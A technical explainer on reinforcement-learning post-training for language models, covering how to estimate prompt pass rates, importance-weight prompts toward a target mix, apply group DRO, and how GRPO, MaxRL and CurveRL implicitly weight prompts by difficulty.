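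The model still learns some prompts slowly, for reasons that remain unclear. A shortage of usable updates only partly explains this, since 22% of these prompts received at least as many usable updates as the average learnable prompt and still improved slowly. Chakma and colleagues did not repeat the earlier attempts to fix the problem, so those attempts remain evidence that extra correct rollouts are not enough. They also tested only the smallest of the three models, with shorter responses and fewer passes over the data. Allowing longer responses when measuring pass rates barely changed which prompts were hard, but they did not repeat the training with longer responses.

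### Cheaper estimates

Measuring 1,023 prompts with 242 rollouts each would take about 248,000 rollouts. Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026) used 296,000 for an entire training run in *Kalman Meets Curriculum*, so measuring every prompt this precisely throughout training is impractical.

Screening prompts first can save rollouts. *SPEED-RL* (2025) describes sampling 4 to 8 responses per prompt and completing the full group only for prompts that look informative. This is risky for hard prompts, because a screen that requires at least one success in 4 responses would reject a prompt with a 10% pass rate 66% of the time.

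Another option is to reuse rollouts that training has already produced. MoPPS, introduced in *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (2025), keeps a running count of successes and failures for each prompt and gives older results less weight. Both counts start at one, so before any discounting, a prompt with 0 successes in 8 rollouts has an estimated success rate of 1/10 rather than 0.

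Zhu and colleagues object that a fixed discount ignores how much the model has changed. They use a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a quantity that drifts between noisy measurements. The filter stores an estimate and a variance for each prompt, on a logit scale, log(p/(1 − p)). After every training step, the variance of every prompt grows in proportion to the size of the change in the model's parameters. When new rollouts arrive, the estimate moves towards them by the fraction

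**old variance / (old variance + variance of the new measurement)**

The estimate therefore changes little for a recently measured prompt and a lot for one that hasn't been measured in a while. On one mathematics dataset, the filter's predictions differed from the pass rates observed in the next 8 rollouts by about 0.15 on average, compared with about 0.40 for MoPPS. The observed rates are noisy, so even a perfect prediction would be off by 0.14 on average for a prompt with a true pass rate of 0.5. Part of the MoPPS error is deliberate, because the method draws its predictions at random from the plausible range to encourage exploration.

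*DARE* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) corrects old rollouts instead. It weights each stored response by its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it, with limits on extreme weights. Suppose 2 of 8 stored responses are correct, and the current model is twice as likely as the older one to write those two and just as likely to write the other six. The estimated pass rate rises from 2/8 to 4/10. If all 8 are wrong, the estimate stays at zero whatever the weights, so this method can miss a prompt that the model has just learned to solve.

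Zhou and colleagues compared several estimators while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Each selected prompts that it estimated the model would solve half the time, and the error is the average distance between 0.5 and the pass rates they actually observed:

| Source of the estimate | Average error |
|---|---|
| Fresh rollouts | 0.169 |
| Past rollouts, reweighted (DARE) | 0.189 |
| Similar prompts with fresh rollouts | 0.278 |
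| Running counts (MoPPS) | 0.284 |
| Past rollouts, unweighted | 0.299 |
| The model's uncertainty about its next tokens | 0.312 |
| The model's own guess at its chance of success | 0.369 |
| No estimate (random selection) | 0.372 |

Asking the model how likely it was to succeed was barely better than choosing at random. But these comparisons mostly cover prompts of medium difficulty. On hard prompts, the difference between a pass rate of 2% and one of 10% often matters, and an average error of 0.15 or 0.19 is far too large to detect it.

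Methods that track each prompt separately also have little data on prompts that are rarely sampled. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training*, train one small model on the results for all prompts, so that recent results on similar prompts can update the estimate for a rarely sampled one. They prove that the best possible predictor using the history of all prompts is at least as accurate as the best one using only a prompt's own history. The theorem does not guarantee that a particular small model will achieve this.

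In *Prompt Curriculum Learning for Efficient LLM Post-Training*, Gao, Kim and colleagues (2025) train a value model alongside the main model to predict each prompt's expected reward. The value model identified prompts of intermediate difficulty 12.1 times faster than sampling rollouts on the MATH dataset and 16.9 times faster on the DeepScaleR dataset. Because they measured speed rather than accuracy and looked for prompts with roughly a 50% chance of success, the figures don't show how well a value model ranks very hard prompts.

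Better estimates do not always produce a better model. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, selecting prompts by the model's own guesses led to the same final accuracy as selecting them by reweighted rollouts, 69.8%, compared with 67.4% for random selection. By contrast, Zhu and colleagues found that their filter beat MoPPS by about 1.6 points on two models and by 7.4 points on a third. Chakma and colleagues removed two sets of hard prompts from training, one with over five times as much usable signal as the other, and the resulting models differed by less than a point. Noisy labels may be good enough for choosing training batches but not for deciding that a prompt is unlearnable.

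### Practical choices

Developers should pool the available rollouts before applying a threshold. When Chakma and colleagues treated 128 rollouts per prompt as a single sample, agreement between repeated measurements was 0.88. Splitting the same number of rollouts into four blocks and requiring all four to label a prompt hard reduced agreement to 0.79. Pooling works best when the rollouts come from the same version of the model, since those from older versions need reweighting or discounting.

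Near a threshold, a continuous weight is better than a yes-or-no label. If all pass rates are equally likely beforehand, a prompt with no successes in 8 rollouts has a 61% chance of a true pass rate below 10%, and a prompt with one success has a 23% chance. A developer can use these probabilities as weights instead of labeling the first prompt hard and the second not hard. Replacing the assumption of equally likely pass rates with their estimated distribution would make the weights more accurate.

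It also helps to use more rollouts on prompts that are hard to place above or below the threshold. Chakma and colleagues tested a rule that used between 8 and 64 rollouts per prompt, stopping once the prompt was clearly on one side. Compared with using 32 rollouts for every prompt, the rule cut the average to 20.3 and reduced the share of prompts placed on the wrong side from 6.7% to 4.9%, as judged against a much larger sample.

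Finally, the estimates need updating as the model changes. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the errors of the existing estimators began to grow after about 40 training steps. A developer can check for this by regularly taking rollouts on a small random sample of prompts and comparing the results with the predictions. The sample has to include prompts that training has skipped, because those have the oldest estimates.

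## Weighting prompts to match a target

A developer who has estimated the target shares can correct for a mismatched training mix by weighting some prompts more than others, without collecting new data. The standard method, importance weighting, is exact on average, but it can be very noisy and does not always change what a large model ends up learning.

### The importance weight

Let P(x) be the probability of prompt x in the target distribution, Q(x) its probability in training, and L(x) the model's expected loss on it. The target risk is the sum of P(x)L(x) over all prompts. Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(x) turns this sum into an average over training prompts:

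**target risk = Σ P(x) L(x) = Σ Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] × L(x)**

The ratio in brackets is the importance weight, w(x). When all the prompts in a region are alike, they have the same weight, which is the region's target share divided by its training share. In the running example, the weight is 0.80/0.95 = 0.84 for easy prompts and 0.20/0.05 = 4 for hard ones. The weighted failure rate on the training mix is then 0.95 × 0.84 × 2% + 0.05 × 4 × 60% = 13.6%, which equals the target risk.

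The derivation divides by Q(x), so the training set must include every kind of prompt that occurs in the target. If it had no hard prompts, the weighted average would be 1.6%, and the calculation would not show that 12 points were missing. The weights also depend on the estimated target shares. If hard prompts really make up 10% of the target, their weight should be 2, and a weight of 4 overcorrects.

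### How much information a weighted sample contains

Large weights make an average depend on fewer examples. The effective sample size measures this loss of precision:

**effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²**

It equals the number of prompts n when all weights are the same, and falls as they become more unequal. Here it is for the running example and for a training set in which only 0.1% of prompts are hard:

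| | 5% hard | 0.1% hard |
|---|---|---|
| Hard prompts among 10,000 | 500 | 10 |
| Weight of an easy prompt | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Weight of a hard prompt | 4 | 200 |
| Effective sample size | about 6,790 | about 246 |

Weighting adds no new hard prompts. In the second training set, ten hard problems count as 2,000, but the model still trains on only ten. If most of them happen to be geometry problems, geometry will get most of the weight in the hard region. With one rollout per prompt, the standard error of the hard failure rate is about 15 percentage points, whatever the weights.

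The effective sample size is only a rule of thumb, because it assumes the loss is unrelated to the weight. In the running example, failures are concentrated among the prompts with large weights, so 10,000 prompts with one rollout each estimate the target failure rate only about as precisely as 5,700 prompts drawn from the target would.

Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, show why the squared weights matter. The average weight under the training distribution is always 1, so the effective sample size is roughly n/E[w²]. The same quantity, E[w²], appears in their guarantee. For a model fixed in advance, a loss between 0 and 1 and a largest weight M, the target risk exceeds the weighted training loss by at most

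**2M ln(1/δ)/(3n) + √(2 E[w²] ln(1/δ)/n)**

with probability at least 1 − δ. At 95% confidence, this margin is about 3 percentage points in the running example and about 20 points when 0.1% of training prompts are hard.

Weights can be far more extreme when they vary from prompt to prompt. In an example from Cortes and colleagues, the training and target inputs both follow bell curves, and E[w²] is finite only if the training curve is more than about 71% as wide as the target curve. In their simulated classification task, weighted training succeeded when the training curve was 75% as wide, but at 30% its error stayed near 50% even with 5,000 examples. The few training points far from the centre received enormous weights and largely determined the result. A developer who derives weights from a classifier could have the same problem if a handful of training prompts look much more like target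 prompts than the rest do.

### Weighting the loss or sampling more often

A developer can multiply the loss on each prompt by its weight, or leave the loss alone and draw prompts in proportion to their weights. Both methods give the same average update, but individual updates differ. Suppose hard prompts make up 5% of the training prompts and 20% of the target, and each batch has 32 prompts. If the developer weights the loss, about 19% of batches contain no hard prompts, and in the rest each hard prompt's loss is multiplied by four. If the developer instead draws hard prompts 20% of the time, fewer than one batch in a thousand has none, and no single prompt dominates the update.

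Sampling has a further advantage in reinforcement learning because every draw produces new rollouts. If the model solves a prompt 2% of the time, a group of 16 rollouts usually contains no success, so the update is zero and multiplying it by 4 has no effect. Drawing the prompt four times gives a 73% chance of at least one success, but uses more of the rollout budget on hard prompts.

Another way to reach the target mix is to discard easy prompts. Keeping all 500 hard prompts and 2,000 easy ones gives 20% hard prompts, but uses only a quarter of the data. Cortes and colleagues note that this kind of sampling needs an average of M training examples for each one it keeps, where M is again the largest weight. For the programming judge in *JURIST*, discarding data did worse than no weighting, but learned weights helped.

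### Clipping large weights

Developers often put an upper limit on the weights. This reduces variance, but it also introduces bias, because the weighted average no longer equals the target risk. The trade-off is easy to see when 0.1% of training prompts are hard:

| Limit on the weight | Hard share of the effective prompt distribution | Effective sample size | Weighted failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
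| None (hard weight 200) | 20% | 246 | 13.6% |
| 50 | 5.9% | 2,300 | 5.4% |
| 20 | 2.4% | 6,460 | 3.4% |
| No weighting | 0.1% | 10,000 | 2.1% |

The last column uses the true failure rates of 2% and 60%, so it shows only the bias. A limit of 20 makes the training set look much more informative but removes most of the emphasis on hard prompts.

Clipping makes most sense when a large weight is probably an estimation error. Cortes and colleagues knew the true weights in their experiment, and clipping had no effect until it reached the largest 1% of them, when it made performance worse. They got better results by sorting the examples by weight, dividing them into groups and giving every example its group's average weight. They chose the number of groups by cross-validation. The model then needed fewer examples to learn than it did with the original weights. Using one weight per region smooths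 the weights in a similar way.

### When weighting changes what a model learns

An unbiased estimate of the target risk is useful for measurement, but training on it does not always give a better model.

Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, showed that importance weights are the best choice for a misspecified model in the limit of unlimited data. A straight line fitted to a curve must be wrong somewhere, and the weights move its errors away from inputs that are common in the target distribution. For a well-specified model, the mix of training inputs does not matter in this limit, because the true parameters minimise the expected loss at every input and so also minimise any weighted average of those losses (Tian, 2024, *Lecture 3*).

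With a moderate amount of data, the best weights lie between equal weights and full importance weights, and Shimodaira chose them by estimating the expected loss. Raising each importance weight to a power between 0 and 1 gives intermediate weights. With a power of one half, the hard weight in the running example is 2, hard prompts make up about 10% of the effective prompt distribution, and the effective sample size is about 9,440. A developer can try several powers and compare the resulting models on held-out target prompts, if there are enough prompts to tell the models apart.

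Ge and colleagues also show how unnecessary weights can hurt a well-specified model. In the running example, if a single parameter governs both regions and every prompt carries the same information about it, the main term in their bound on the excess loss is 1.47 times as large with weights as without. Weighting reduces the effective number of prompts by the same factor, from 10,000 to 6,790. If each region has its own parameter, the bounds with and without weights are equal, because fitting one region does not affect the fit in the other.

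Ge and colleagues also note that plain training is provably suboptimal for some nonparametric models, whose complexity is not fixed in advance. A language model with billions of parameters and only a few thousand post-training prompts may be closer to that case. This is another reason not to rely on their theorem, though it does not prove that weights will help.

Byrd and Lipton trained deep networks to classify images of cats and dogs, weighting the two classes at ratios from 1:256 to 256:1. After 1,000 passes through the data, models trained with different ratios classified a similar share of test images as dogs. On average, 82% of these models agreed on the label of a test image, compared with 78% of models trained with the same ratio but different random starting points.

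Byrd and Lipton's proposed explanation comes from work on linear classifiers. Once a classifier separates the training examples perfectly, it can keep lowering its loss by scaling up its parameters. The examples closest to the boundary then dominate the loss, and the boundary settles as far from them as possible. Its final position depends on where the examples lie, which weighting or duplicating them doesn't change. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later gave a formal theory of this effect. Removing examples can change which ones are closest to the boundary, and Byrd and Lipton found that it also changed the classifier's predictions. L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters, restored some of the weights' effect, but the strength of that effect then depended on the penalty as well as the weights, and there was no obvious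 rule for choosing the penalty.

The effect of the weights took a long time to fade. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases, and the models with the most extreme weights took more than 100 passes over the data to settle. Developers typically fine-tuned BERT for 3 or 4 passes, and R1-Zero was trained for only 1.6. Weights should therefore still matter in most language-model post-training, although their effect may fade when a developer makes many passes over a small, specialised dataset. However, the experiments weighted categories in a classification task, which is quite different from weighting prompts that call for long responses.

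Hu, Liu and colleagues provide more direct evidence. Their *Dr. Post-Training* method uses a small target sample to decide which training examples can influence each update. They tested it in supervised fine-tuning and in reinforcement learning with both human preferences and verifiable rewards. The gains were largest where the general and target data were most misaligned, while standard training remained competitive where the two were aligned. The method does not use importance weights, but these results suggest that correcting a small mismatch would help little.

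### When there are target prompts but no way to check the answers

Importance weighting requires a loss that the developer can compute on training prompts and reweight. A developer may instead have plenty of target prompts but no reliable way to check the answers, for example because only an expert could check them. Training directly on those prompts removes the mismatch in prompts, but the developer needs another source of training signal. A teacher model can provide one, but the student may learn the teacher's mistakes.

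Hu, Zhang and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Iterative Calibration and Learning*, propose a method called IterCaL that corrects the teacher on source prompts, where a verifier is available, and trains the student on target prompts. Each round has four steps:

1. The original teacher answers a source prompt, and the algorithm picks a random token in that answer. The student supplies an alternative to that token.
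2. A frozen pretrained model picks one of the two tokens according to its own probabilities and completes the answer.
3. The verifier scores the completed answer. The algorithm keeps the comparison with a probability that rises with the reward, and moves an adjustable copy of the teacher towards the chosen token.
4. The student answers target prompts, and training moves it towards the adjusted teacher.

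They prove, without requiring a limit on the importance weights, that the student approaches the best one its architecture allows, even if that architecture cannot represent the ideal policy. In a constructed example with eight target prompts, direct imitation failed to find the best student even though the teacher outperformed every possible student. The teacher leaned slightly towards the same verdict on two prompts whose correct verdicts were opposite.

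The coverage requirement remains in another form. The same teacher parameters have to be right for source and target prompts, and the source comparisons have to contain information about all of them. If the teacher's correction transfers imperfectly, the guarantee allows an extra loss of up to 2λHδ, where λ is the strength of the penalty for departing from the pretrained model, H is the maximum answer length in tokens, and δ is the largest error in the log-probability of a token. With λ = 0.01, δ = 0.01 and answers of 10,000 tokens, the extra term is 2. Rewards only range from 0 to 1, so the bound would be too loose to be useful for long chains of reasoning. The schedule in the proof also uses about 1.5 million target rollouts for 1,000 source rewards. The results are entirely theoretical, and Hu, Zhang and Simchi-Levi leave tests on language models to future work.

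### When the target itself is unknown

A developer who cannot estimate the target shares has no importance weights to use. Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, instead prepares for the worst possible mix. It divides prompts into groups and chooses the model parameters θ to solve

**min over θ of max over q of Σ q_b L_b(θ)**

where L_b is the average loss in group b and q is any set of group shares that sum to one. The worst mix consists entirely of the group with the highest loss, so the method minimises the loss of the worst group.

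This protection can be expensive on average prompts. Suppose that a developer can replace the model in the running example with one that does better on hard prompts and worse on easy ones:

| | Easy failures | Hard failures | Worst group | Target risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 2% | 60% | 60% | 13.6% |
| Alternative | 15% | 50% | 50% | 22.0% |

Group DRO selects the alternative, even though that model fails much more often on the target. When 80% of target prompts are easy, a 10-point improvement on hard prompts offsets at most a 2.5-point increase in easy failures. Partial knowledge of the target helps avoid this kind of choice. If hard prompts make up between 10% and 30% of the target, the developer can minimize the worst-case failure rate over just that range. The worst case is 30% hard prompts, where the current model still has the lower failure rate, at 19.4% against 25.5%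 for the alternative.

Group DRO can also give the most weight to prompts that the model never solves, which produce no update under GRPO. This happens when the groups reflect difficulty and the loss is the failure rate, because the unsolved prompts then form a group with a loss of 100%.

Prompts with wrong reference answers end up in the same group because the verifier rejects correct responses to them. If the group starts with 300 unsolved prompts and 100 mislabelled ones, and the model learns to solve 250 of the unsolved prompts, the mislabelled share rises from 25% to 67%. Mislabelled prompts can do more damage than unsolvable ones because the occasional rollout that matches the wrong answer earns a reward, and the large weight amplifies that reward.

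### Prompt-GDRO

*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) adapts group DRO to GRPO in a method called Prompt-GDRO. The method sorts prompts into ten groups by a running estimate of pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight rollouts is correct. A prompt changes group only when its estimate crosses a boundary by a set margin, which reduces switching caused by noise.

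The algorithm keeps a moving average S_b of the loss in each group and gives every prompt in the group a weight of

**min(exp(0.65 × S_b), 15)**

with limits on extreme values of S_b. It multiplies the GRPO scores of the prompt's rollouts by this weight. This weighting is called adversarial because it puts more weight wherever the current loss is higher. The exponential is a softened version of the worst-group rule, so groups with slightly lower losses keep some weight.

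Prompt-GDRO uses each group's average loss because total loss would favour common groups. If 90% of a batch has an average loss of 0.1 and 2% has an average loss of 0.9, the common group's total loss is five times the rare group's. Prompt-GDRO also corrects for each group's share of the batch so that rare groups aren't at a disadvantage. A group's influence on the update is still its share multiplied by its weight. A group with 2% of the prompts and the maximum weight of 15 would supply about 23% of the total weight if all other prompts had a weight of 1.

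Panaganti and colleagues trained three Qwen3 base models on about 14,000 mathematics problems and tested them on six mathematics and science benchmarks:

| Model | Pass@8 with GRPO | Pass@8 with Prompt-GDRO | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 50.74% | 55.68% | 9.74% |
| Qwen3 4B | 56.31% | 63.70% | 13.13% |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.04% | 67.60% | 8.96% |

The absolute gains are between 4.9 and 7.4 percentage points. Each result comes from the best checkpoint of its run, which tends to inflate the results of both methods. In a separate test on the MATH dataset, accuracy in the worst group rose from 33.9% with GRPO to 39.6%.

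Average accuracy over single responses also rose on all six benchmarks for all three models, so these tests found no decline on average prompts. But they would not detect one on everyday requests or other kinds of work. The experiments also don't show that weighting is the best way to help harder groups. A companion method, Rollout-GDRO, kept the prompt weights equal and varied the number of rollouts per prompt from 2 to 12, keeping the baseline's average of 4. Its relative gains in pass@8 were 10.64%, 10.59% and 9.20%.

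Prompt-GDRO gave most of the extra weight to groups with a pass@8 between 0.6 and 0.9, not to the hardest prompts. If the rollouts are independent, that range corresponds to a pass rate of roughly 11% to 25%. The loss may explain this weighting. Instead of the failure rate, Prompt-GDRO uses the GRPO objective with its sign reversed, plus a small penalty for departing from the initial model. GRPO scores average to zero within each set of rollouts, so this loss stays near zero for every prompt until the model has moved away from the version that generated the rollouts. When all of a prompt's rollouts fail, every score is zero and only the penalty remains.

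This choice helps keep unsolvable prompts from dominating the weights, but it makes the method follow the worst-group objective only loosely. It does not remove the risk from wrong labels, and Panaganti and colleagues list sensitivity to noisy difficulty estimates and unreliable verifiers among the open problems. Despite the reweighting, about 45% of prompts were still in the hardest group for the 1.7B model, the smallest, at the end of training, with a pass@8 below 0.1 (a pass rate below about 1.3%).

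## How reinforcement learning objectives weight prompts by pass rate

An importance weight depends on how common a prompt is in the target and training distributions. Reinforcement learning algorithms also weight prompts by how often the model solves them, sometimes without the developer intending it. For example, GRPO introduces such a weighting by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards.

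### One formula for several objectives

With a reward of 0 or 1, the expected reward on a prompt is its pass rate p. The gradient ∇p is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises p fastest. Training to maximize expected reward moves the parameters along the average of ∇p over the training prompts.

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that several popular algorithms instead maximize the average of h(p), where h is an increasing function that differs between algorithms. By the chain rule, the gradient of h(p) is h′(p) × ∇p, so all of these algorithms share one form:

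**update = average over training prompts of w(p) × ∇p, where w(p) = h′(p)**

The weight w(p) is how much a small improvement at pass rate p counts toward the objective. For expected reward, h(p) = p, so the weight is 1 everywhere. Raising a pass rate from 1% to 2% then counts as much as raising it from 50% to 51%.

To derive GRPO's weight, start with how an algorithm estimates ∇p. Each rollout has a direction that would make it more probable, the gradient of its log-probability. Multiplying this direction by the rollout's reward and averaging over many rollouts gives ∇p. Subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change the result, because the directions themselves average to zero. (Probabilities sum to one, so the model cannot make all of its responses more probable at once.)

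With many rollouts per prompt, GRPO's score for a rollout with reward r is (r − p)/√(p(1 − p)). The subtraction has no effect on the average update, but the division multiplies it by

**w(p) = 1/√(p(1 − p))**

GRPO weights each prompt by the slope of h(p) = 2 arcsin √p, where p is the prompt's pass rate. Davis and Recht say they do not know why h would be a good function to maximize. The weight is lowest, at 2, for a pass rate of 50% and rises to about 10 at both 1% and 99%, so GRPO puts extra weight on very easy prompts as well as very hard ones.

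In practice, GRPO samples only a few rollouts per prompt, which limits how large the weights can get. Davis and Recht's exact formula for N rollouts per prompt implies that GRPO's weight cannot exceed √(N − 1), or 3.9 for the groups of 16 that DeepSeek used for R1. At a pass rate of 1%, the exact weight is about 3.7, compared with 10 in the limit of infinitely many rollouts, because most groups contain no success and produce no update.

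### Maximum likelihood and MaxRL

Another choice is h(p) = log p, which has slope 1/p. Doubling a pass rate then adds the same amount to the objective at any level, so going from 1% to 2% counts as much as going from 50% to 100%. Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026) favour this objective in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* because log p is the log-likelihood of a correct answer, which supervised classifiers are normally trained to maximize.

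The difficulty is that a developer cannot compute 1/p for a prompt that the model has not yet solved. Tajwar and colleagues' method, MaxRL, approximates the objective with a fixed number of rollouts. It starts from a standard expansion of the logarithm:

**log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …]**

The term (1 − p)^k is the probability that k independent rollouts all fail, which is 1 − pass@k. Raising log p therefore means raising a weighted sum of pass@1, pass@2, pass@3 and so on, in which pass@k has a weight of 1/k. The gradient of pass@k is k(1 − p)^(k−1) × ∇p, so the factor k cancels and each term contributes (1 − p)^(k−1) to the weight on ∇p. Keeping the first T terms gives

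**w(p) = 1 + (1 − p) + … + (1 − p)^(T−1) = (1 − (1 − p)^T)/p**

With T = 1, the objective is expected reward. As T grows, the weight approaches 1/p. For a prompt the model almost never solves, the weight is close to T.

Expected-reward training adds up the directions of the correct rollouts and divides by the total number of rollouts, N. MaxRL divides by the number of correct rollouts, K, and skips the prompt if K is zero. The average direction of a correct rollout is ∇p/p, which is the gradient of log p. At least one of N rollouts is correct with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. Multiplying this probability by ∇p/p gives MaxRL's average update, which is ∇p times the weight above with T = N.

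At a pass rate of 1% with T = 16, the weight is 0.149/0.01, or about 15, whereas exact maximum likelihood would give 100. Reaching a weight of 95 would take about 300 rollouts. Tajwar and colleagues' recommended version also subtracts the group's average reward to reduce noise, which lowers T to N − 1 and the weight to 14. Extra rollouts under MaxRL therefore reduce noise and also shift the objective further towards hard prompts.

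Davis and Recht describe how to follow the gradient of log p exactly by sampling until the model has produced a set number of correct responses. At a pass rate of 1%, each correct response takes 100 rollouts on average.

| Pass rate | Expected reward | GRPO (many rollouts) | MaxRL, T = 16 | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10.1 | 14.9 | 100 |
| 5% | 1 | 4.6 | 11.2 | 20 |
| 50% | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
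| 95% | 1 | 4.6 | 1.05 | 1.05 |

Only the ratios within a column matter, because multiplying every weight by the same number has the same effect as changing the size of the training step.

### The effective prompt distribution and CurveRL

Sun and colleagues point out that weighting prompts by pass rate is equivalent to changing the prompt marginal. If Q(x) is the training probability of prompt x, the *effective prompt distribution* is

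**Q(x) × w(p(x)) / Z**

where Z rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The update points in the same direction as one from expected-reward training on prompts from this new distribution. The distribution moves during training, because the weights change whenever the pass rates do.

Suppose each hard prompt in the running example has a pass rate of 0.4 and each easy one a pass rate of 0.98. Maximum likelihood raises the hard prompts' share of the effective prompt distribution from 5% to 11%. GRPO lowers that share from 5% to 1.5% because it gives each easy prompt a weight of 7.1 and each hard prompt a weight of 2.0.

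Sun and colleagues object to any weight that depends only on a prompt's own pass rate. Early in training, most pass rates may be close to zero, so such a rule gives most prompts nearly the same weight, even though some are within the model's reach and others are not. The same thing happens near a pass rate of 1 late in training. Their method, CurveRL, uses a prompt's position among recent pass rates instead. Let F(p) be the share of recent prompts with a pass rate of p or lower, and let f(p) be the density of prompts at p. CurveRL maximizes the average of log F(p), with F held fixed during each update, which gives

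**w(p) = f(p)/F(p)**

Dividing by F gives more weight to prompts that rank low by pass rate, and multiplying by f gives more weight to common pass rates. If pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then F(p) = p and f(p) = 1, so the weight is 1/p, the same as for maximum likelihood.

CurveRL estimates both quantities with a histogram of pass rates from the last 10 training steps, leaving out prompts whose rollouts were all correct or all wrong. With 8 rollouts per prompt, the remaining pass rates can take seven values, from 1/8 to 7/8. The table below shows the calculation for two invented sets of 100 recent prompts, one from early in training and one from late. The weights are scaled so that a prompt with one success in eight has a weight of 1.

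| Successes out of 8 | Maximum likelihood weight | Early: prompts | Early: CurveRL weight | Late: prompts | Late: CurveRL weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 40 | 1.00 | 5 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 20 | 0.33 | 5 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 10 | 0.14 | 10 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 10 | 0.13 | 10 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 10 | 0.11 | 10 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 5 | 0.05 | 20 | 0.33 |
| 7 | 0.14 | 5 | 0.05 | 40 | 0.40 |

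In the early set, CurveRL puts more of its weight on the hardest solvable prompts than maximum likelihood does. In the late set, it gives prompts with seven successes almost three times the weight that maximum likelihood gives them, because many prompts have that pass rate.

The density factor has a drawback when the training mix doesn't match the target prompts. If easy prompts are overrepresented, their pass rates are common, so CurveRL gives them more weight. It computes the weights from the training distribution, without using information about the target.

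### Gradient mass

A large weight doesn't guarantee a large influence on the update, because ∇p is itself small when the model almost always fails or almost always succeeds. Let S be the average direction of a prompt's correct rollouts and F the average direction of its wrong ones (unrelated to CurveRL's F). The directions of all rollouts average to zero, so pS + (1 − p)F = 0. Only correct rollouts earn a reward, so ∇p = pS. Combining the two equations gives

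**∇p = p(1 − p) × (S − F)**

A model learns from the contrast between right and wrong responses, and a prompt with a pass rate near 0 or 1 rarely produces both.

Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, call the total push on a prompt's successful rollouts its positive *gradient mass*. When the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward, the push on failures is equally large, and both are equal to

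**gradient mass = w(p) × p(1 − p)**

| Objective | Weight | Gradient mass | Mass at p = 0.5 | Mass at p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 1 | p(1 − p) | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| GRPO | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | √(p(1 − p)) | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Maximum likelihood | 1/p | 1 − p | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| MaxRL, T = 16 | (1 − (1 − p)^T)/p | (1 − p)(1 − (1 − p)^T) | 0.50 | 0.53 |

Under expected reward, a prompt that the model solves half the time has 5.3 times the gradient mass of one that it solves 5% of the time. GRPO reduces this ratio to 2.3. It gives the harder prompt a higher *weight* (4.6 compared with 2), but this only partly makes up for that prompt's shortage of successes. Exact maximum likelihood gives the harder prompt 1.9 times as much mass as the easier one. MaxRL with T = 16 gives the two almost equal mass.

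Training on pass@k gives each prompt a gradient mass proportional to p(1 − p)^k, where p is the prompt's pass rate. This mass is highest at p = 1/(k + 1), or about 11% for pass@8. Davis and Recht note that dividing GRPO's scores by the variance instead of the standard deviation approximately maximizes the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). The weight is then 1/(p(1 − p)), which gives every prompt the same gradient mass.

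Gradient mass is only a rough measure of influence because it leaves out the size of S − F. Comparing masses across prompts assumes that this size is similar everywhere, which Decugis and colleagues list as a limitation of their analysis. Tajwar and colleagues measured gradients directly for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH problems and found that MaxRL produced its largest gradients on prompts with pass rates near zero, unlike GRPO and expected-reward training. This broadly agrees with the formulas.

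Gradient directions also matter, because dissimilar gradients partly cancel when summed. Chakma and colleagues found that gradients from easy prompts were more alike than those from hard prompts, so the hard region's share of the gradient mass may be larger than its share of the actual update.

Gradient mass also depends on what the algorithm subtracts from the reward. If it subtracts nothing, expected-reward training pushes only on successes, and their mass is p instead of p(1 − p). The average update is the same in both cases. Gradient mass describes the size of the pushes that produce the update, while the weight determines the objective.

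### The running example

Each region's share of the total gradient mass depends on its share of the prompts and on the mass per prompt. Under expected reward, an easy prompt has a mass of 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196 and a hard one has 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The easy region's total is 0.95 × 0.0196 = 0.0186 and the hard region's is 0.05 × 0.24 = 0.0120. Hard prompts therefore make up 5% of the training set but supply 39% of the mass. The last column of the table below shows the same calculation with the target shares, which importance weights can reproduce.

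| Objective | Hard prompts' share of gradient mass, training mix | The same, target mix |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 39% | 75% |
| GRPO (many rollouts) | 16% | 47% |
| Maximum likelihood | 61% | 88% |

GRPO gives the hard region the smallest share, although people often describe it as favouring hard prompts, which it does when pass rates are near zero. Here the hard prompts have a pass rate of 0.4, where GRPO's weight is close to its minimum, and the easy prompts have pass rates near 1, where its weight is high. With groups of 16, GRPO's exact shares are 26% and 63%, because 72% of the groups for easy prompts are entirely correct and produce no update. These shares are still below those for expected reward.

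With the target mix, maximum likelihood gives hard prompts 88% of the gradient mass, which is also their share of the target risk. The two shares are equal because a prompt's gradient mass under maximum likelihood is its failure rate, 1 − p. Multiplying a region's failure rate f by its target share t gives t × f, the region's term in the formula for target risk.

Despite this match, maximum likelihood reduces the target risk more slowly than expected reward with the target mix. The target risk is one minus the average pass rate on target prompts, so the expected-reward update lowers it most for a small step. That update gives hard prompts 75% of the mass. Maximum likelihood pushes in proportion to the number of failures, even on prompts where the same push would raise the pass rate less.

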